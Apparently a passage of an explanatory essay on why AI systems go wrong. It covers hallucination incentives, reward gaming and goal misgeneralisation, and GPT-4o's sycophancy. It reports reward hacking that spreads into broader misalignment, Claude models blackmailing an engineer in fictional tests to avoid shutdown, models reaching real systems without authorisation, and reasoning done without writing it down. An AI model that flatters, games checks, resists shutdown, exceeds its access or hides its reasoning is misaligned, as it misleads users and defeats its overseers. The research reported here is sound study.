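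Another experiment tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the system gave no answer. The published scores imply the following error rates.

| Model | Correct, without → with the safeguard | Wrong, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
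| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Most users would probably accept that tradeoff, but a company that reported only accuracy would look worse for adopting the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues propose adding *open rubrics*, which state the scoring in the question itself, to existing tests. With an open rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. The improvement at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because for that case the researchers changed the safeguard so that it picked the better of the two answers and never withheld one.

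These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the model's caution lowered its accuracy score, so a company can evidently act against that incentive. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and blaming the whole field's tests suits a company that also chooses its own training rewards.

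### Three other explanations

Some theorists think false statements are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model must hallucinate on at least one input. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output, where a computer could in principle calculate both. They list all possible models and construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one input. This kind of argument could reveal a fault in AI in general, because it covers models nobody has built yet.

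Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and programming it to say "I don't know" to everything else. Both sides are right, because Xu's definition counts "I don't know" as a mismatch whenever a correct answer exists. The proof therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly. It doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods when it could decline to answer, or how often a chatbot will invent a court case.

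Another explanation is that the fault lies with the people who rate answers during later training. Companies commonly show raters several answers and train the model towards the ones the raters prefer. Raters who can't check a fact may prefer the answer that sounds sure of it, and the model then learns to sound sure. This would also be a problem of incentives, but better public tests wouldn't be enough to fix it, because the training reward would have to change.

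The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Müller and colleagues cite research in which raters preferred answers that agreed with them, and other research in which users relied too much on confident wrong answers. OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also fit the explanation. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right until reinforcement learning weakened that match. But training on human ratings has also reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

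The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to the word "hallucination". A person who hallucinates misperceives the world, but a language model, in Müller and colleagues' summary of their argument, is indifferent to truth. It produces true and false sentences by the same process, so a false one isn't a malfunction. If so, the fault lies in the purpose people give a text predictor when they use it as a source of facts.

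This describes pretraining well but later training less well, because developers now often reward models for answers that a program has checked. Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal states differ between real and invented material. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small language model as it wrote citations. Given one real and one invented citation, the classifier correctly identified which was which about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations, so the signal may be specific to citations. Naboulsi warns against concluding that the model knows a citation is fake.

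### Fake citations

Invented references are a useful test because the argument about birthdays does not explain them well. Researchers advertise their work, so few references appear only once. In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the technique may be at fault here, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Naboulsi tested the rival idea that rewards in training teach models to fabricate. An answer with references looks well supported to anyone who doesn't look them up, so rewarding answers that look supported would also reward invented references. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before putting any question to a model. The study used 900 questions about American federal case law, medicine and other academic research. Well-known sources exist for a third of the questions, only obscure sources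 for another third, and none for the rest.

Twelve models answered every question under each of four instructions. They came from three families with publicly downloadable weights, each represented by a base model and three versions from successive stages of later training. Naboulsi could therefore compare a model with its earlier versions, and compare the same model's answers under different instructions.

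Changing the instruction gave the clearest result. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of answers containing an invented one rose from 34% to 74% in the models trained further after pretraining. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources led to a rate about 28 percentage points lower than asking for citations, so length alone can't explain the rise. In the three base models the rate fell from 9% to under 1%, mostly because they stopped citing anything. That drop is weak evidence about base models in general, since the rate rose from 48% to 72% in a fourth one that Naboulsi added later.

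Fabrication also rose with later training, from about 5% in the base models to 57% in the final versions on questions with obscure sources. Most of the increase came during the first stage of this training, in which developers train a model to imitate sample answers. Nobody scores the model's own answers at that stage, so a reward for convincing raters can't be the main reason for the increase.

The prediction that mattered most for the reward explanation also failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most on the obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it, because a model would gain the most from inventing a reference there. It rose about equally on the well-known ones. Twelve models gave the study only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83%. The effect still didn't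 appear, and the estimated rise was now slightly larger on the well-known questions.

A simpler explanation fits these results. Later training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that can't look anything up can obey "give two citations" only by inventing some. The fault would then lie in both the model's inability and an instruction that doesn't allow for failure. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, and that testing it would require changing the reward during training.

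Naboulsi also trained a simple grading program on surface features, such as the number of citations, but not on whether the citations were real. It scored the final versions' answers above the base models' answers 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. Any company that rewards the number of sources without checking them therefore rewards fabrication, whether or not present models learned to fabricate this way.

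The exact rates are uncertain because a language model with web search classified the citations as real or fabricated, and it made errors. In a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, without a second checker, 12 of the 60 citations the model had labeled fabricated were real. The differences between instructions are large enough that errors of this size would not eliminate them.

### Changing the payoff

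If incentives drive guessing, changing the payoff should change how often a model guesses. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* without retraining the model. They told GPT-5 mini that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. They also asked for its confidence and gave it principles such as always telling the truth. On questions about obscure facts, it answered 56% of the time, and 36% of those answers were false. Without the payoffs, it answered 76% of the time, and 43% of those answers were false. Removing the principles instead raised the share of false answers to 42%.

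The size of the stated penalty for a wrong answer hardly mattered. With a penalty of 1 and 0.4 points for abstaining, answering beats abstaining only above 70% confidence. With a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to 99.4%, so the model should have nearly stopped answering, but the share of its answers that were false went from 41.8% to 42.5%. When Zong and colleagues offered 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 for a correct answer, abstaining was always the better choice, yet the model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right. Mentioning a reward for abstaining made the model more cautious, but it plainly wasn't using the point values to calculate when to answer.

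Training with a different reward is a stronger test because it changes the model itself. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
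| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| +0.3 | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

In the top row, abstaining earns −0.5. A blind guess among four options earns the same on average, because it is right a quarter of the time. Abstaining therefore has no advantage over a blind guess and, as expected, neither model abstained. Further down, both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. Because the technique and the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that incentives in training affect guessing.

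The same +0.3 reward for abstaining affected the two models very differently. Qwen made far fewer errors than before training, when it got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong with "I don't know" as an option. Granite stopped answering altogether. Ability probably explains much of the difference. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite was right 47% of the time, so its average score per answer was slightly below zero. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time and averaged 0.35, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. A reward for abstaining works best on a model that is often right and can identify its doubtful answers.

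On open-ended mathematics problems, the technique limited what a change in grading could achieve. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses a model already produces, and Granite almost never answered "I don't know" to these problems. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it still never abstained. When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which "I don't know" had randomly replaced 30% of the answers, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained 39% of the time. Its errors fell from 54% before any training to 26%, but its correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%. The study used small models and about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

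### Why some models guess less

Models differ greatly in how often they guess. One measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than no answer, on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. On the plain SimpleQA questions, this rate was 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini, based on results that Kalai and colleagues report. Among the four models in the safeguard experiment, the rate before the safeguard ranged from about 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 97% for Gemini 3 Pro.

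Companies built all of these models by broadly similar methods. If those methods forced models to guess at rates like 97%, GPT-5-mini could not have a rate of 25%. Its lower rate is evidence that neither the method as a whole nor AI itself is to blame for frequent guessing, though it comes from one model on one test.

The comparison doesn't show what OpenAI did differently with GPT-5-mini. The company may have used another training reward, other data or other instructions, or set a higher threshold for answering. A small change may be enough to produce such a gap. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its rate from 25% to 98%, just above o4-mini's rate on the plain questions, without any change to the model.

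The rates also can't show whether caution reduces the number of correct answers, because they leave correct answers out. Each model's rate covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly, so the set of questions differs between models. The experiments also counted correct answers, and caution usually reduced them, though by widely varying amounts. GPT-5-mini gave up 6 correct answers per hundred questions to avoid 56 wrong ones. Qwen, trained with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, gave up about 17 to avoid 17. Granite, trained with the same reward, never answered a question, which gave it a perfect guessing rate of 0%.

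A hospital choosing between two of these models would therefore need to know how many of its questions each model gets right and how many it gets wrong. The hospital would also have to decide how many unanswered questions it would accept to avoid one invented drug dose.

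## Systems that meet the measure and miss the intention

A chatbot may guess because its developers' tests reward guessing. Other systems pursue something that their scoring never rewarded. The two failures can look identical, since in both a capable system pursues the wrong thing, but the fixes differ. Developers have to change the training objective to fix the first kind, while in the second the objective may be fine, with the fault in the training data or the technique.

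Researchers have mostly studied the difference between measure and intention in *reinforcement learning*, where a system tries actions and training makes those that earn a higher score, or *reward*, more likely.

### Outer and inner alignment

The usual names for the two problems come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). *Outer alignment* means making what the training objective measures match what the programmers intend, and *inner alignment* means making the trained system's own goal match that objective.

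"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so in those mazes reaching a door and reaching something red are rewarded equally. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may walk to the red objects. The reward correctly specified doors, so this is not a failure of outer alignment, the match between the reward and what the designers want.

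Strictly, inner alignment applies only to a trained system that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches possible plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. Behaviour alone can't show whether a neural network contains such a search, so Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, *behavioural objective*, for the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve. Most experiments establish only a behavioural objective, and many researchers now use "inner alignment" loosely to cover that as well.

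A hand-written rule can't have an inner alignment problem, because it isn't trained and so can't pick up a different goal that way. The problem can arise when a method selects a system by its results. Hubinger and colleagues offer biological evolution, only as an analogy. Evolution favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet people often decide not to have children.

### What the behaviour would have earned

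Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple way to tell the failures apart. The unwanted behaviour scores highly on the reward if the reward was badly chosen, and poorly if the system learned the wrong goal. An assessor can therefore use the reward as training calculated it to compare what the unwanted behaviour would have scored with what the intended behaviour would have scored in the same situation.

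A system may also score low because it is incompetent. To check for this, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely a recorded sequence of moves would be if the system were pursuing some goal, averaged over a list of possible goals, with how likely it would be if the system were reacting without any goal. The system has learned a wrong goal if its reward is low and the first probability is higher. In a small grid world, they put the chance of goal-directed behaviour at 0.9999 for a program that kept travelling to where its target used to be, and at 0.0674 for one that got stuck when they changed its starting point. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, where an assessor has to judge competence by watching.

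OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of a badly chosen reward, in which the company trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

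The objective was at fault, because the unwanted behaviour earned more reward than the intended behaviour. A better learning technique would have made things worse by finding the lagoon sooner. The AI Incident Database nevertheless labels the main cause as "AI", and an engineer couldn't tell from that label that the objective was the problem.

DeepMind (2020) explains more exactly what was wrong with the CoastRunners reward. Developers often reward an agent for intermediate steps because a single reward at the finish line is hard to learn from. These intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that every position on the course has a fixed value, and the agent's reward for moving is the difference in value between its old and new positions. A boat that advances from 30% to 40% of the course gains 10 points and loses them if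 it drifts back, so it gains nothing by circling back to where it started. The CoastRunners targets gave the boat points again on every lap.

Builders usually can't escape the problem by picking a somewhat better proxy. *Gaming* a proxy means raising the score on it while lowering the score on the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that some change of behaviour will game any proxy that isn't equivalent to the true goal, unless the proxy or the goal gives everything the same score. The proof assumes that the system can behave in any possible way, including choosing actions at random with any set of probabilities. If the system has only a finite list of behaviours to choose from, proxies that can't be gamed do exist. The proof also doesn't show how likely training is to find the behaviour that games the proxy.

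### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced the opposite failure in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The levels differed in other ways, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. After training, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place.

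The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Missing the coin earned 0, while collecting it would have earned 10. By the same test as before, the reward was not at fault, because the agent's behavior earned no reward.

The reward formula was correct even for a coin in the middle of a level, and the researchers could repair the agent without changing it. One could still call the reward incomplete, because "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same in training, so the agent had no reason to prefer the first. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with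 coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere.

So the training data were at fault, but the technique contributed too. In a second game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. Langosco and colleagues then trained the agent with the cheese placed at varying positions near the corner. Going to the corner no longer always reached the cheese, but the agent still relied on it until the cheese was spread over quite a large region. Ambiguous data can't fully explain that. Something in the way these networks learn makes it easier for them to learn to seek a location than to seek cheese.

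A different technique may help. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained a standard agent and one built on another algorithm, ACE, on levels with the coin at the right. It reports that ACE learned to go for the coin. But ACE also kept learning in the new levels, though without any information about rewards there, so it had data that an agent trained only on the old levels lacks. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the technique.

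It can also be hard to say which wrong goal a system has learned. The agent in the original CoinRun experiment had two parts, one that chose its moves and one that estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. If the agent had been following its own estimates, it would have stopped at the wall. It went through all 114 times it got there, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

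In a third game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of them were useless. Because keys had been scarce in training, the agent had come to treat collecting them as an end rather than a means of opening chests.

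### A chatbot that flattered its users

Systems trained on video games are easier to assess because everybody knows the reward. Commercial chatbots learn from a mixture of rewards that companies rarely describe. OpenAI gave an unusually full account after it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

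During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards its chat models for being correct, helpful, safe and so on. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and the other changes weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A useful reward can do damage simply because it is given too much weight. Suppose, for example, that two rewards each score an honest reply and a flattering one out of 10.

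| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary reward | 8 | 5 |
| User ratings | 5 | 9 |
| Total if ratings count for 10% | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The flattering reply scores higher overall once the ratings count for more than three-sevenths (about 43%) of the total. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary reward is still higher for the honest reply by the same margin as before.

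If something like this happened, flattery earned a high reward and the training objective was at fault. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that reinforcement learning malfunctioned. The company's published guidelines for its models' behavior explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the gap between intention and objective is well documented. The diagnosis is only probable, however. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no reward scores, and reported no experiment retraining the model without the added reward. It had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

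The decision to release the update was a separate failure. OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and it went with the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

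The trial could hardly have revealed the fault, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings will look better in a trial that counts them. OpenAI also overruled its testers, who were the only independent check.

Commercial incentives probably affected how much OpenAI trusted good ratings. The account mentions no pressure from revenue or competitors and presents the release as a misreading of user feedback. But OpenAI had good reason to want a model that people enjoy, as social media companies do when they rank posts by engagement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement, put the number of weekly users at 500 million and admitted to having given too much weight to short-term feedback. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing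 instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The speed of this reversal is evidence against the idea that it wanted flattery as such.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future releases, even when user trials look good. This changes how it decides whether to release a model, but fixing the objective would require changing how user ratings are used or which ones count.

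### When learned cheating spreads

In the boat race, the bad reward produced only the behaviour it rewarded, but in language models the effects can be broader. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. "Reward hacking" means gaming a reward, which on coding tasks involves getting a program past the automatic checks without solving the problem. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the study's main finding was that models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's own training environments became misaligned more broadly.

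The training gave a high reward for cheating, which suggests a fault in the objective. It also produced wider misbehaviour that the tasks didn't reward, so part of the fault seems to lie in what the model learned.

The study also changed how the training instructions described cheating, while keeping the reward the same. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable for the task, the models still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. A common explanation is that a model trained to break a rule learns something general about breaking rules, whereas a model trained to do something its instructions permit learns only about that task.

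The fault therefore lies in both the reward and the wording of the instructions. The reward made the harm possible, since the models would have had nothing to generalise from if the checks had caught the cheating. The wording affected how far the harm spread. An engineer could reduce the harm by changing either, but only a better reward would also stop the cheating.

How far the result holds for other models is uncertain. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for the same effect outside a company's real training. A commenter on their post pointed out that instructions asking the model to cheat had led to the most misbehaviour on average, which seems to contradict Anthropic's finding. But the rates were low on every test except one, and the error bars were fairly wide, so this is weak evidence against that finding.

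The starting model matters as well. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems, with 26 kinds of loophole, that the research group built to study how cheating emerges. Getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than the group expected. It suspects that the models it used, from the Qwen 3 family, tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to the next. When the group trained models on examples instead, OpenAI's GPT-OSS family carried the habit over much more readily than Qwen 3 did. These experiments covered only spread between coding problems and did not test whether cheating leads to worse conduct elsewhere. Still, they give another reason to doubt that anyone could predict a model's behaviour from its reward.

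### How far training in good conduct carries over

If bad habits can spread from one task to another, good ones might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic. Earlier research had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 was among them. The researchers considered three explanations:

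- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was rewarding such behaviour by accident.
- The behaviour had spread from training in other skills.
- The safety training had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes many stories about AIs that turn on people.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas it had to act on its own, using tools such as email. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training was tied mainly to the Claude character.

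The next table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
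| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to *users* who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, the tens of millions of tokens of good behaviour in the second row barely helped, even though the situations were very like the tests. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. The advice to users did as well with a small fraction of the text, although the AI faced no dilemma of its own in those conversations. The quality of the advice was critical. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate was 19%.

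Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in a separate, broader audit. Anthropic used such training for two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The training met the developers' own test, which had become a proxy, without achieving the test's purpose.

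In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The 65% baseline differs from the 22% in the table because this experiment used a different starting point and a single test.

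These results are strong evidence that the content of training matters when the purpose stays the same, but weaker evidence about the original cause, since a repair can work without undoing whatever went wrong. To rule out the first two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues relied partly on the finding that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But they ran that stage only on tasks chosen to make the model less harmful. If the trouble had come from training in coding or other skills, this experiment would probably have missed it. Good examples can fill gaps in safety training, but they don't repair a bad objective. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

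In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten faults were understood well enough to have public tests, and OpenAI had no such test in its release process when it approved the flattering update.

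Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December update on the priorities of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside a model as it works, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training carries over and some doesn't. It does suggest that seven months later Anthropic still couldn't reliably produce training that carries over.

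Recent incidents support the more cautious view. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either kind of failure could produce that willingness to do harm. Training might have rewarded finishing the task without counting damage along the way, or the models might have learned from harmless exercises that anything within reach was part of the exercise. To tell which, an investigator would need to know the rewards used in training and calculate how much reward the break-ins would have received.

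Even that calculation would not show what the model had learned, which Lindsey says is getting harder to determine. Investigators have relied on the reasoning that models write out before they act, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey's team has therefore moved towards tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour from a model's internal activity.

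Hubinger, who helped define inner and outer alignment in 2019, now works at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under the username evhub (2025), he judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

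## Judging a system that does what its owners want

A system can also do harm when its training objective matches what its owners want and the trained system pursues that objective, which leaves an engineer nothing to repair. In one version of the hypothetical bank example, the bank wanted staff who would never ask for part-time hours, and its program found them.

To test whether the purpose is at fault, an assessor can keep the technology, change the purpose or the incentive behind it, and see whether the harm remains. The bank could use the same regression to find applicants likely to want part-time hours, and offer them part-time contracts. If carers then benefit from the score that used to exclude them, the fault lay in the purpose. The new purpose has to be one the organisation could realistically adopt, because any program becomes harmless if its owner stops using it. The assessor also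 has to check that the harm hasn't moved to somebody else.

### Ranking posts by reactions or by request

Social media companies mostly rank posts by *engagement*, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply, share or linger. Engagement is only a proxy for whether a post is worth reading, but it is close to the actual goal of a company that sells advertising, because people who stay longer see more advertisements.

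*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured what this ranking did on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two lists of posts through each user's browser: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which list each came from. Comparing the two lists separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow.

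| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see political posts like this | −0.18 |

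The ranking made readers happier as well as angrier. Overall, they wanted the posts it chose very slightly more than those in the chronological ranking, but they wanted its political posts less. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so it worked by the company's measure.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the roughly twenty posts gathered for each user by whether that user had asked for more like them, and kept the top ten. This list was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer posts by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who choose their own posts may therefore end up with calmer feeds that also confirm what they already believe. Breaking ties in favour of the less hostile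 post greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side.

This is a controlled but incomplete comparison of goals. Twitter never ran the alternative as a live feed, and its engagement ranking had already selected about half of the twenty posts. The researchers also knew what each user wanted, while a company would have to predict it from occasional surveys, so a real feed of this kind would probably do worse. The study measured reactions to single posts, and Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties. Still, sorting the same posts by a different score removed much of the anger, which is good evidence against blaming automated ranking as such.

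### Cheap shifts and fake nudes

Starbucks used scheduling software that matched staffing to expected demand, which benefited the company but hurt its workers. In 2014 the New York Times described a barista who had a small son and rarely learned her hours more than three days before the working week began.

A hypothetical café needs 20 hours of work on a quiet day and 28 on a busy one. It pays $15 an hour and can't tell which kind of day is coming until the evening before. If half the days are busy and the software sets the hours at the last moment, wages average $360 a day. If the café promises two weeks' notice, it has to schedule 28 hours of work every day, which costs $420. Demand is equally hard to predict under both plans, so the $60 saving from late scheduling comes from shifting the uncertainty from the café to its staff, whose combined pay then varies between $300 and $420 a day.

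The same software can produce either schedule, since a notice period is just one more condition on its search. Starbucks partly ran this test. Soon after the article, it promised at least a week's notice and said it would stop making the same person close a shop at night and open it the next morning. A year later the newspaper reported that the company was falling short of its promises, probably because it had changed its stated purpose but managers still had to keep labour costs low.

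Nudification apps make fake nude pictures of real people, and the harm is what customers pay for. The European Union has banned them since December 2026. People also use the same technique, which fills in part of a picture so that it looks real, to remove strangers from holiday photographs. Changing the purpose of the apps would remove the harm only by removing the product. Improving the technique would make the fakes more convincing and so more damaging to the people in them. A seller may reply that the user chooses whose picture to upload, which is a fair defence of a general image editor that somebody has misused, but not of an app whose maker advertises it for undressing people.

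### Deciding people's treatment by prediction

Prediction may be unable to serve other purposes, even ones that sound reasonable. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then deciding how to treat them on that basis. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending. The paper raises seven objections. The right-hand column below is a judgement about what each one concerns.

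| Objection | What is at fault |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions | Purpose |
| The recorded outcome differs from the one people care about | Training objective |
| The people in the data differ from the people the program judges | Data |
| Many social outcomes can't be predicted accurately | Purpose |
| Adjusting the program doesn't cure disparities between groups | Data and purpose |
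| People can't effectively contest decisions | Purpose and method |
| People change their behaviour to suit the program | Training objective |

The objection about decisions would hold even for a perfect program. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a hearing, but that doesn't mean it should jail him, since a text message or a bus fare might get him there. The court needed to find out what would help defendants attend, rather than who would fail to appear.

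Some outcomes may be hard to predict with any method. In a competition whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams used whatever methods they liked to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction for several thousand American families. The best entries did little better than a simple formula with four inputs. If a family's future depends on events that nobody has recorded, changing the method won't help, and the fault lies in basing decisions on such a prediction. Newer methods may do somewhat better, so a buyer should ask for the measured accuracy of the particular program.

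The objection about contesting decisions also involves an incentive. A complicated model is harder to explain than a points system, which is a problem with the method. But a proper appeal also needs a person with time to reconsider the case, and paying that person uses up the savings that made the program attractive.

Wang and colleagues have changed how they state their conclusion. On the web page summarising their paper, they say people should consider such programs illegitimate by default, unless the developer can justify them. In the version published in 2024, they argue that the practice fails "on its own terms". The newer claim is easier to test, because it requires only that the programs fall short of the accuracy, efficiency and fairness that their sellers promise.

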